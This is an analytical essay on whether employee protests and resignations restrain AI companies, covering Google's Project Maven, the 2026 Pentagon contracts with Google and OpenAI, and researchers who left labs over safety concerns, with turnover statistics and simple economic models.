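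Then the lab accepts a $120 million contract, loses 100 objectors and replaces them with people who knew about the weapons work when they applied. If it is offered another $60 million contract the next year, only 50 of the remaining objectors will leave, at a cost of $50 million. Having taken the larger contract, the lab will now accept one it would have refused before, because fewer workers would quit over it.

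The calculation counts only resignations, but people who object may stay and ask what a customer plans to do with a product, argue for a safeguard or warn a manager that a project has changed. Schneider and colleagues suggest that a weapons maker may restrict sales to conflict areas because its senior managers find the sales repugnant. If such managers never join or soon leave, there may be no one at the firm to propose the restriction.

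*Joining the Dark Side* (Tait, 2022), a master's thesis, raises the possibility that some industries are not inherently harmful, and that employees' actions determine whether they do harm. If people refuse to work in such an industry, the resulting change of staff could do more harm than their refusals prevent.

The second experiment gives a rough idea of how large the effect could be. A hired worker could pay 0.20 francs to reduce the harm from the gun job or increase the good from the beneficial job. Across both jobs, the more honest participants paid in 40% of cases and the others in 16%. In a team with five of each, about 2.8 people would pay. If less honest workers replaced the more honest five, the number would fall to 1.6.

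But workers behaved better in the harmful job than in the beneficial one, paying the 0.20 francs 17 percentage points more often. The harmful job also paid better, and accounting for wages reduced the difference to 10 points, which could have been due to chance. Workers in the harmful job may have felt they could afford to pay, or wanted to make up for the job they had taken.

A firm that pays well for unpleasant work may therefore get somewhat better conduct from its remaining staff than you would expect from their values. But the experiment made good conduct unusually easy, because every worker knew what harm the job did and could reduce it with little sacrifice, and no manager disapproved. A company employee may have to find out about the harm and then risk losing a promotion by objecting to it. Someone who took the job because the harm did not bother them is unlikely to do either.

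### What leavers take with them

A researcher who resigns may take away knowledge that a replacement needs a year to acquire, and may publicly explain why they left unless a gag clause forbids it. Both raise the firm's loss above the cost of recruiting a replacement. If each departure cost the lab $3 million instead of $1 million, accepting the $120 million contract would lead to $300 million in losses from departing staff. The lab would refuse the contract and, because its objectors would stay, would still have a reason to refuse the next one.

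The threat of losing workers restrains a firm only if managers foresee the loss. Once workers have left, the firm has lost their knowledge, and that loss gives it a reason for restraint only if changing course would bring them back or keep others from leaving. Managers can learn from damaging resignations to be more careful, but the firm will then have fewer employees who might leave over its conduct.

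Damage to a firm's reputation lasts longer because it affects people who have not yet applied. In the town with 100 workers, the firm that needed 40 paid no premium. If a public resignation makes ten of the willing 40 refuse to work there, the firm has to recruit ten people from among the objectors. The tenth least bothered objector wants an extra $10,000 a year, and the firm has to pay that premium on all 40 posts, which adds $400,000 a year. If 60 people had been willing at the start, the same resignation would have cost the firm nothing. Bad publicity therefore puts much more pressure on a firm that has few willing applicants to spare.

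There is hardly any direct evidence on how many recruits a public resignation deters. The recruiting troubles that Facebook and the tobacco companies reported followed years of bad publicity or a major scandal, and nobody has separated the effect of departing staff from the effect of the news.

A firm can also try to repair its reputation without changing its business. Schneider and colleagues cite internal documents from British American Tobacco (1998) and Philip Morris (1999) as evidence that tobacco companies aimed image campaigns at potential recruits. If a $100,000 campaign won back the ten workers in the town, the firm would save $300,000 in the first year and keep the harmful business.

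## What have employee protests against defence contracts achieved?

Employee protests helped end Google's part in Project Maven in 2018. In 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI protested against new Pentagon contracts and achieved much less. OpenAI agreed to renegotiate parts of its deal, but Google signed its contract within hours of its employees' public letter. Both companies were competing hard for AI researchers at the time, so a shortage of talent was not enough to make a protest succeed.

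### How Google gave up Project Maven

In September 2017, Google signed the Maven contract, under which its engineers would build software to find, classify and, to a limited extent, track objects in drone footage for Air Force analysts. The work needed a lot of attention from Google's staff. According to an internal timeline described in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), a general met 50 members of the project team, and Google staff visited an Air Force base to meet the product's future users. Engineers could have slowed the project directly by refusing to take part.

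The contract was small at first. The leaked emails put the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, of which Google would get $15 million over 18 months. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff it was worth only $9 million. The emails describe the later $250 million a year as budgeted spending, which may include other contractors' shares. If Google had kept the same share as in the first deal, it would have received $125 million to $150 million a year. Executives also thought Maven was "directly related" to the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth $10 billion over ten years.

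News of the contract broke in March 2018. By mid-May, thousands of employees had signed the letter against it and about a dozen had resigned. On 1 June, Fortune reported, Greene told her staff that there would be "no follow-on to Maven".

The theory can explain this decision. The break-even calculation for the hypothetical lab assumed that each departure would cost $1 million. By the same calculation, losing 50 of the 4,000 employees who signed would have cancelled a year's profit even on the full $250 million. The $1 million estimate is probably too high for employees who were not AI specialists, but managers also had to consider recruits who might never apply.

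AI specialists were scarce. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) cites a report that people with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. It also cites a small British survey in which 16% of people in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all tech workers. In 2019 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, advised researchers to "vote with their feet". He said there weren't enough of them to go around, which gave each one a lot of power.

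Greene reportedly cited the backlash, not recruitment, as the reason Google would not choose to pursue Maven now. She said the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to a Gizmodo report quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). The backlash included months of bad press as well as the staff protest. Executives had worried about the press before any employee objected. In September 2017 Fei-Fei Li, the cloud division's head scientist, warned colleagues that the deal was "red meat to the media".

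The decision was also fairly easy to carry out. The employees' letter had asked Google to cancel the contract, but Google let it expire in March 2019. Project Maven continued, and the Pentagon had given it another $100 million one month after the news broke. In March 2019, The Intercept (2019) reported on an email in which a senior Google executive seemed to hedge on whether the company would fully cut its ties to the project.

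The protest had a wider result in June 2018, when Google published a set of AI principles. The company promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". In October it withdrew from the competition for the JEDI contract. Google said it was unsure the work would fit its principles, but Fortune (2018) reports that it also objected to the Pentagon's plan to give the whole contract to one company. Carpenter (2021) credits the withdrawal to lobbying by thousands of employees. This may overstate their influence, because a company that expects to lose a competition loses nothing by withdrawing on principle. Google's withdrawal from JEDI is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than Maven, even though JEDI was worth far more.

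### Protests that failed at Microsoft and Amazon

Workers at other companies also protested. Tech workers petitioned IBM, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as Google, to stay out of "the business of war" (Fortune, 2018). Staff at Microsoft and Amazon also published open letters in 2018. Belfield counts campaigns against work for immigration agencies among those that did not clearly succeed. In 2019, Microsoft employees asked the company to cancel a contract to supply headsets to the US Army. Chief executive Satya Nadella refused, saying that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions elected in democracies.

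Amazon and Microsoft already dominated the sale of cloud services to the government, so they had more to lose than Google did. ETCentric's *Google Plans Not to Renew its Defense Department Contract* quotes a New York Times remark that the two companies had "aggressively pursued Pentagon contracts". Their employees may also have been less opposed to military work. Google had avoided most of it, so someone who joined in 2015 could reasonably expect not to work on weapons. An engineer with strong objections to military work had less reason to choose Microsoft.

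### Google's return to defence work

Carpenter reports that by November 2021 Google was seeking a share of the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a Pentagon project similar to JEDI. Google's withdrawal from large defence cloud contracts had lasted about three years.

The written promise lasted longer, until February 2025, when Google removed the language on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", according to International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026). By December the Pentagon had launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gave all defence personnel access to Google's Gemini chatbot. In March 2026 Google added AI agents for unclassified work.

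In Besley and Ghatak's model, workers respond to a compromise mission only if the employer can commit to it. Google's principles helped calm a staff revolt, but the company could delete them once the revolt was over. DeepMind's researchers had two further promises to rely on, according to *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, by Alex Turner, a research scientist there until June 2026. Hassabis has said that the agreement under which Google bought DeepMind in 2014 ruled out military and intelligence uses of its technology. In 2018 the laboratory pledged not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner adds that after the 2025 change, Hassabis said the company's principles had not changed.

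### The Pentagon's new terms

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept contracts that allowed "any lawful use" of their models. Legal experts told Nolan that US authorities can legally buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI, so "lawful use" could in practice include what amounts to mass surveillance of Americans.

The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove the limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance from its existing contract. The company refused in late February, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's managers may have considered their staff, but there is no sign that a protest forced them to refuse.

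Employees of Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter supporting the same limits. In March several of them also signed an amicus brief, a document in which outsiders advise a court, to support Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Turner says in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that he recruited eight of the 18 signers from DeepMind. He also persuaded Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to sign.

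The brief may have had some effect on the Pentagon. Turner quotes a New York Times report from 18 March that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven. The signatures added to their concern that the company might back out again. A history of protest had made Google a less attractive supplier, an effect that the models of motivated workers leave out. But this effect can also work against the protesters, because a company that wants the contract has a reason to prove to its customer that it will ignore its staff.

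### OpenAI renegotiates

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. It said the contract protected the limits Anthropic had insisted on, but some analysts found wide loopholes. Researchers at OpenAI objected, at least one senior employee resigned, and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman, the chief executive, later apologised and called his actions "opportunistic and sloppy", according to The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026). He said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of the deal.

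OpenAI kept the contract, so the concession was modest. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's terms seemed to guarantee that the government would not use its models for certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance. But he warned that OpenAI had published only part of the contract and that other clauses might undermine the guarantee.

### Google signs

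On 27 April 2026 about 600 Google employees, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, published a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive. They wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes", according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). They asked Google to reject all classified work because they would have no way to discover or stop harmful uses on secret networks. Quartz reported that they also wanted Google to disclose its current defence contracts and set up an ethics board that included employees. One person involved told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times, that there was "almost total consensus" in DeepMind against the programme.

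Google signed the deal with the Pentagon the same day. Staff had little chance to organise sooner because managers never announced the negotiations. Turner had spent March warning senior managers that Google would accept the Pentagon's terms, but they kept assuring him that it would not. He learned of the deal from a group chat at 11:45 pm.

The contract lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". It says the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. But Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", and it must adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

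Critics say that the limits are therefore only advice. Bullock reads the agreement as letting the government do anything lawful and requiring Google to remove any technical safeguard that gets in the way. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, said that on the available evidence the agreement was "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's.

Google defends the deal in more general terms. It told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. A spokesperson later told the BBC that the company follows a consistent process for reviewing public-sector contracts, including compliance with its acceptable use policy and AI principles (王, 2026, *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*). The principles still call for human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. None of this addresses Bullock's point about what Google could do if the Pentagon ignored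 the limits.

Managers also reassured staff that the military would get access only through an API, an interface for sending requests to the model. With an ordinary API, Google could check those requests for misuse. Turner thinks the classified version probably runs on servers inside a secure military network, with no connection back to Google. If so, the reassurance is true but doesn't help, because Google can't see what anyone asks the model to do.

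Turner reports that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently after an internal ethics review, so the company may still refuse projects that are obviously weapons. Such a review is much less useful for a general-purpose model, because the company doesn't know in advance how the model will be used and may never find out.

### The researchers who resigned

Turner left on 9 June 2026 without another job. He was open to some military work, including some classified contracts. He had written a 25-page proposal with contract language that would rule out some uses, such as targeting without human control, and allow others, such as missile defence. Hassabis sent it to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner an assessment.

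René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, announced his resignation the same month. He told colleagues that he was a pacifist and would not work for militaries engaged in "offensive warfare", according to Business Today (2026).

Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, said in April that he was "incredibly ashamed" of the deal, but he did not resign until October. He told the BBC that Google's oversight was too weak for it to deploy AI responsibly in military and classified settings, or to develop superintelligent AI safely. He said Google seemed to have no power to veto the Pentagon's uses and to know little about them.

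Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned later that month. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on electricity grids. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she began to doubt the company when she learned of Project Nimbus, a contract that supplies AI tools to Israel's military. She stopped work the day after the April deal, using sick leave and holiday. In her farewell letter, she wrote that she no longer expected Google's technology to benefit society overall. She also spoke to the BBC, despite contract terms that she said barred her from ever criticising Google.

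These four people would have needed very different concessions to stay, so a company can't assume that one change to a contract will keep all its objectors. Binding limits and real oversight might have kept Turner, and perhaps Kirsch. Mayrhofer would probably have left over any contract that supported offensive warfare, and Liguori had come to oppose the race to build general-purpose AI itself.

There were four named resignations in 2026, compared with a dozen or more over Maven, but the 2026 letter also had far fewer signatures. It had about 600 when Google signed the deal and around 1,000 by early May, or roughly one named resignation for every 150 to 250 signatures, compared with about one for every 300 over Maven. The true number of resignations in 2026 is higher, because the BBC also spoke to other people who had left or were leaving.

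The timing of the 2026 resignations was much less favourable than in 2018. Employees resigned over Maven while Google was still deciding whether to renew, so each departure gave managers reason to expect more. The 2026 resignations came between six weeks and six months after Google had signed, too late to prevent that contract, though they could still affect the next one.

### Could Jeff Dean have stopped the deal?

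Turner did not expect a mass resignation to work. He reasoned that Google could replace 100 ordinary research engineers, but that AI teams depend on a few stars. Ten stars, or even one, might be enough. Google could also break up a larger group more easily by offering some members large bonuses to stay.

The one person Turner had in mind was Dean, Google's 30th employee, who helped to lead the Gemini project. Dean had signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons and had publicly opposed using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. Turner wrote a petition to him, which about 250 colleagues signed. Over lunch in March, Turner proposed that Dean lead a new body to review government contracts, but Dean did not take up the idea.

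Turner believes that Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to leave. He guesses that Dean made no threat, because otherwise the contract would contain at least some binding limits. His reasoning assumes that a threat would have worked, but if Pichai feared the government more than losing Dean, it could have failed and left the contract as it is. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposed limits, but thinks Google could then have walked away.

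Dean left Google in August 2026, although Pichai tried to keep him. As Turner acknowledges, no public evidence connects Dean's departure to the contract. His departure also doesn't settle the argument, because leaving months after the signing, with no public demand attached, is very different from threatening to leave during negotiations.

### The case for working with the military

Many AI workers have no objection to defence contracts. In Aiken and colleagues' 2020 survey, less than a quarter of respondents felt negative about working on projects with Defense Department funding. At Google, 1,000 signatures are less than 1% of the workforce. Some employees who didn't sign had never heard of the letter and others feared the consequences of signing, so we can't conclude that they supported the contracts, but they probably didn't all agree with the signers.

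The main argument for these contracts is democratic. Voters choose the government, and courts and legislators can restrain it, but nobody elected Google's researchers. On this view, a company has no right to veto lawful military operations. Satya Nadella gave a similar reason for refusing Microsoft employees' demands in 2019.

Hassabis has made a related argument that companies have to work with their governments if democratic countries are to stay ahead in AI. Someone who believes this may think refusing to help is more dangerous than helping, especially if the work then goes to a less careful supplier or a hostile state gains the advantage. Much of the work is also far from the battlefield. The 2026 agreements cover transport and planning as well as combat operations.

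Turner replies that a company can help its government without accepting every use of its products. It could supply missile defence but refuse to build profiles of citizens who are not suspected of anything. This seems right, since suppliers often set conditions on what they sell, but the harder disagreement is over who decides whether an unclear use is acceptable. Turner proposes giving a review body at Google a say, whereas the contract Google signed leaves the decision to the Pentagon.

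Employees who believe in military work are mission-motivated too. If Google had refused the contract to please its critics, it might have disappointed these employees, and some could have moved to a competitor that had signed.

### Why the protests had different results

| | Google, 2018 | OpenAI, 2026 | Google, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the contract | $15 million over 18 months, with much more expected | Up to $200 million | Up to $200 million |
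| Known resignations | At least a dozen, before the decision | At least one senior employee | At least four, after the signing |
| Public reaction | Months of bad press | Customer boycotts | Less scrutiny than OpenAI |
| Government threat to firms that refuse | None comparable | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Contract lapsed | Company agreed to renegotiate parts | Company kept the contract |

The size of the contracts does not explain much. The 2026 agreements were worth more than Google's first Maven contract, but Maven could have brought in over $100 million a year. Both also offered a way into much larger budgets, which in 2018 meant the JEDI contract. In 2026 the US defence budget included $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, according to The Next Web, and the Pentagon was asking for $54.6 billion for a single autonomous warfare group the next year.

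The cost of refusing had changed much more. In 2018 Google lost the contract and any work that might have followed. By April 2026 it had seen the government order agencies and defence contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. Suppose similar treatment would have cost Google $2 billion a year in sales at a 20% margin. The lost profit would be $400 million a year, equal to the cost of 400 resignations at $1 million each. That is two-thirds of the people who had signed the letter when Google made its decision, compared with about one in 80 for Maven.

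Google's competitors were willing to do military work in both years. Amazon was a contender for Maven, and EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 1 May 2026 the Pentagon named eight companies, including Google, that had agreements for AI on classified networks. But in 2026 Google could point out that nearly all its rivals had accepted similar terms. That made the deal easier to defend and left objectors with fewer other employers to move to.

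The Pentagon also needed less from the objectors. Belfield described AI workers in 2020 as "veto players", people whose agreement is necessary before anything can change. The description fitted Maven, which needed engineers to build a product for the Air Force. Gemini already existed, so a DeepMind researcher who refused to work with the military would have made little difference to the contract. To withhold their labour from the Pentagon, researchers would have to stop improving Gemini for everyone, which is a much bigger step than refusing one project.

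The 2026 protest failed despite support from senior staff. More than 20 directors and vice presidents signed the letter, and Google's chief scientist had publicly sided with Anthropic in court. But a signature harms a firm only if the signer might leave, and no senior leader is known to have threatened to leave before Google signed the contract.

A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some colleagues had not heard of the letter, because Google had said so little about the contract. Google had also closed many of the internal mailing lists that had made it easier to organise in 2018.

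### Pressure from workers and from customers

OpenAI's case is the hardest to interpret because staff dissent and customer boycotts came at about the same time. Two months later, Google's employees protested too, but its customers took less notice and the company made no publicly known concessions. This suggests that the boycotts mattered at OpenAI, but it is only one rough comparison, and the companies differ in other ways. ChatGPT is OpenAI's main product, whereas Google has many other sources of income, and losing one AI researcher removes a larger share of OpenAI's workforce than of Google's.

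Workers can also cause some of the pressure that seems to come from customers. Belfield argues that consumer companies such as Google are more sensitive to public opinion than firms such as Palantir, which sell to large clients, and that tech workers have been good at attracting media attention. The Maven letter gave reporters a story about Google's own engineers turning against the company. If Greene gave up the contract mainly because of the bad press, the employees still deserve much of the credit, but they succeeded by embarrassing the company in public. That kind of influence doesn't depend on workers being hard to replace, and it would be much weaker at a defence contractor with no consumers to lose.

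## Do researchers leave AI labs over safety?

Since 2024, at least seven people have publicly resigned from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind because they thought AI companies were taking too little care. Some of them gave up shares or turned down offers from other labs. But this group is a tiny fraction of the people who change jobs in the industry. Pay, shares and frustration with an employer explain the overall movement between jobs at least as well as safety concerns do.

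### Moves to a more cautious rival

In 2021 a group of former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. Dario Amodei, its chief executive and previously OpenAI's vice president of research, has said the founders expected models to become more capable as they grew, but didn't think size alone would make them safe. Anthropic's founding meant that later critics of OpenAI could do similar work at a company with a reputation for more caution.

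Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", Fortune (2024) reported. He and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had led its Superalignment team, which studied how to keep control of AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing resources, but Leike said it had been "struggling for compute", according to Lawfare. He joined Anthropic later in May, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

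By August, eight more people who worked on the safety of future AI systems had left OpenAI, including John Schulman, one of its founders. Fortune (2024) got the names from Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned that spring because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. The list doesn't show why each person left. Schulman went to Anthropic, but left about six months later for a start-up run by OpenAI's former chief technology officer.

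### Moves out of the industry

In 2026, Jacob Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic, which he considered more careful, but he resigned after four months there and gave up on AI labs altogether. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. CP24's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) quotes his announcement of 8 September, which accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI systems that far exceed human abilities and can design their own successors.

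Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of breaking its own rules. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that competitive pressure would make companies cut corners. He believes that no company can responsibly build AI more capable than people unless governments intervene or the labs slow down together.

He left Anthropic two months before he would have received his first shares, which staff get after six months, though he still owns shares in OpenAI. Kokotajlo had been willing to lose more, giving up OpenAI shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth rather than promise not to criticise the company.

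Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of AI companies' models. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argues that competition pushes every frontier company to invest too little in safety. He also worries that a company could lose control of its systems without the public finding out, and he wants to show that independent checks are possible.

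Josh Engels left DeepMind's safety team for METR at about the same time. 王 reports that he liked his job and had offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, but thought the risks had become too high. Engels puts the chance of losing control of AI above 20% and says "There are no adults in the room" (刘, 2026, *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练*). Bilal Chughtai also resigned from DeepMind, warning that AI might be advancing faster than research on how to make it do what people intend (Kanchwala, 2026, *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*).

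David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in the autumn after three and a half years, during which he wrote the safety reports for 12 of its launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI had succeeded by trial and error and that this approach was no longer safe. He wanted AI companies to plan as slowly as nuclear power stations do, with enough layers of backup that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research systems and working more with outside testers (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). Robinson did not announce a new employer, so he may be moving to a rival, though nothing he wrote suggests it.

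### How each move affects the labs

Moving to a rival and leaving the industry may have the same motive, but they affect competition between labs differently. Suppose a researcher brings in $5 million a year more than they cost, whichever lab employs them. The table shows what happens when one lab is more cautious than another.

| Move | Example | Change in the cautious lab's position relative to its rival |
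|---|---|---|
| From the rival to the cautious lab | Leike, 2024 | $10 million better |
| From the rival to a nonprofit | Engels, 2026 | $5 million better |
| From the cautious lab to a nonprofit | Benton, 2026 | $5 million worse |

When Leike moved, his old employer lost a researcher and a competitor gained one. If many researchers make similar moves, caution helps a lab recruit, and its rivals have a reason to become more cautious too. Benton's move instead put Anthropic at a disadvantage, because it lost a researcher while its competitors lost nobody.

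The lab that has recruited the most people who worry about safety is the most exposed to departures like Benton's. Coxon joined Anthropic because of its reputation for caution and left because it wasn't cautious enough for him. He might still be working on pretraining at OpenAI if he had never cared about safety.

Leike could compare labs and choose the better one, but Coxon judged them all against a standard he thought no company could meet alone. Stricter testing at Anthropic would probably not have kept him, since he had no complaint about its conduct so far. The risk of losing an employee gives a company no reason to change if nothing it can do by itself will keep them.

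People who join METR may still restrain the labs by testing their models. 刘 reports that METR does this for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and has access to their most capable internal systems. A good evaluator there can find a danger that a company would rather not publicise. This check depends on the companies continuing to give METR access, and it has nothing to do with competition for staff.

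Leaving for a nonprofit is better evidence of conscience than leaving for a rival lab. Leike went from one well-funded lab to another, so we can't tell how much he would have given up. Engels had offers from two companies that were preparing to go public, but he chose a nonprofit, which has no shares. Nobody has published the salaries, so we can't compare his sacrifice with the roughly 20% lower pay that Stern's biologists accepted.

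### Hires and departures

The best figures on the wider movement of staff come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical talent. In August 2026 it compiled public information on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, excluding managers, interns and non-technical staff. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 such workers for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

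A lab's ratio of hires to departures depends on how fast the lab is growing as well as on how many people leave. Imagined side by side, two labs might each start the year with 100 researchers and lose ten. If one grows to 110, it must hire 20 people, and its ratio is 2. If the other grows to 250, it must hire 160, and its ratio is 16. The second lab looks far better at keeping people, although both lost the same share of their staff. So although Anthropic's ratio is eleven times DeepMind's, DeepMind's staff aren't necessarily eleven times as likely to leave.

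The effect of growth can be removed with a little algebra. If a lab's staff grows by a fraction *g* in a year and a fraction *x* of them leave, it has to hire *g* + *x*. The number of hires per departure is therefore

*r* = (*g* + *x*)/*x* = 1 + *g*/*x*,

which gives *x* = *g*/(*r* − 1). Zeki also estimated how fast each lab's research and engineering staff had grown, though Nolan gives no growth rate for Meta.

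| Lab | Hires per departure | Growth per year | Implied share leaving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 7% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 27% |

On these figures, DeepMind's staff leave about four times as often as Anthropic's. But the growth rates and ratios cover different periods. The growth rates are averages since 2022, while the ratios cover either 2025 or one quarter of 2026, which had not ended when Zeki compiled its data. If DeepMind's growth had slowed to 10% a year by the summer of 2026, for example, a ratio of 2 would mean that only 10% of its staff were leaving each year, not far above Anthropic's 7%.

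Slower growth alone could explain the fall in DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures. A lab that loses 5% of its staff every year has a ratio of 12 when it grows by 55% and 2 when it grows by 5%. Departures have probably risen too, since DeepMind has lost many well-known people, but it's unclear from the ratio by how much.

The percentages in the table also divide departures by a lab's staff at the start of the year. Dividing by average staff over the year would give rates of about 4%, 14% and 24%, with a nearly sixfold gap between Anthropic and DeepMind. Part of any such gap exists because many of Anthropic's staff are new. At its reported growth rate, about 60% of the people there at the end of a year joined during it. Most of them have had little time to become disillusioned, and many would lose their first shares if they left. Anthropic's exit rate may well rise when its growth slows.

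Public resignations over safety make up very little of this movement. If only one in ten of the 20,900 people in Zeki's data left each year, about 2,000 would leave annually. Five people at the three labs (Benton, Engels, Chughtai, Coxon and Robinson) publicly cited safety between August and early October 2026. Others surely left for the same reason and said nothing, but safety would be a common reason only if there were hundreds of them.

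### Other reasons for leaving DeepMind

Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Anthropic's share could reflect researchers' preference for a careful lab, but Anthropic was also hiring very fast, and a lab with many vacancies will attract many of a competitor's leavers whatever its reputation. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing Anthropic's share of all hiring in the industry. More than a third of the leavers went to Meta or OpenAI, neither of which has Anthropic's reputation for caution.

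Five current and former DeepMind employees gave Nolan several reasons for the departures: large cash offers from companies such as Meta and Microsoft, low morale, frustration about Google's position in the AI race, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. None of these reasons is about safety, and someone frustrated that Google has fallen behind probably doesn't want it to slow down.

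Shares give researchers a strong incentive to join a lab before it goes public, when they may gain far more than any salary would bring, and to stay until they can sell. Anthropic's low exit rate therefore has a purely financial explanation. Mills notes that the Google researchers who resigned over safety did so after years of work, presumably once their shares had vested. Wealth may make it easier for researchers to act on their principles, so more of them could resign over safety after their labs go public.

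Access to computing power is a weaker explanation for the departures. Leike's complaint about it was a complaint about safety, because his team needed the computers for safety research. People left DeepMind despite its access to Google's enormous computing resources, and those who went to METR are very unlikely to have moved for better hardware.

DeepMind's limits on publishing are a more plausible cause. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had introduced stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI that it considered strategically sensitive. Researchers found it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in Google's products or revealed valuable techniques. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing research. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that the decline in hiring and retention coincided with the tighter rules.

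The annoyance is consistent with Stern's finding that employers could pay biologists much less if they let them publish. But the timing is weak evidence that the new rules caused the fall in DeepMind's ratio. Nolan gives the ratio only for 2023 and 2026, so the fall may have begun before the rules changed. And 39% of those who left went to OpenAI or Anthropic, which also keep many of their methods secret. People who most wanted to publish would more likely have gone to a university.

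The limits may have mattered more as a sign of how DeepMind had changed. One former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". This is a broken mission in the sense of Besley and Ghatak's model, but the mission was open-ended science. DeepMind could satisfy these people by giving them back their old projects, without making Gemini safer.

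The most famous departures are also the hardest to explain. In June 2026, within days of each other, Noam Shazeer left DeepMind for OpenAI and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins, left for Anthropic. Neither gave a public reason. Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*, doubts that money decided it, since both were already very rich, and guesses that Jumper saw better scientific opportunities at Anthropic. Shazeer had left Google once before, in 2021, because it was too slow to turn its chatbot into a product, which suggests, if anything, that he was impatient with caution.

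Google's shares fell by more than 5% on the following Monday, which Kahn attributes to the two departures. Other news may have contributed, but investors evidently think losing such people hurts the company. DeepMind has also had trouble replacing its language-model specialists, who made up 19.2% of the people who left in the year to August and 15.6% of those who joined. This group would have a lot of leverage if it made a demand, but so far there is little sign that most of its members are demanding safety.

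### What Meta's money could buy

In the summer of 2025 Meta began hiring from its competitors to staff a new superintelligence lab. Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer disputed this, telling staff that only a few senior people could expect such sums and that they weren't simple signing bonuses. Several OpenAI researchers accepted Meta's offers. Google began to award some researchers shares that they would own sooner than usual, which Kahn describes as a defence against pay packages like Meta's.

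That July, Amodei said Anthropic would not match Meta's offers to individual employees, because it would be unfair to pay one person ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague. He said many employees had turned Meta down, and that Meta was trying to buy commitment to the mission, which money could not do.

Anthropic also had a financial reason to refuse to match outside offers. If 20 of 1,000 employees had offers worth an extra $10 million a year, matching them would cost $200 million a year. Under a rule of equal pay for equal skill, many of their colleagues would be entitled to the same raise, and giving it to all 1,000 would cost $10 billion a year. Refusing was the better choice only if few of the 20 would leave. Amodei evidently expected that, and Anthropic's 22 hires per departure that year suggest he was right.

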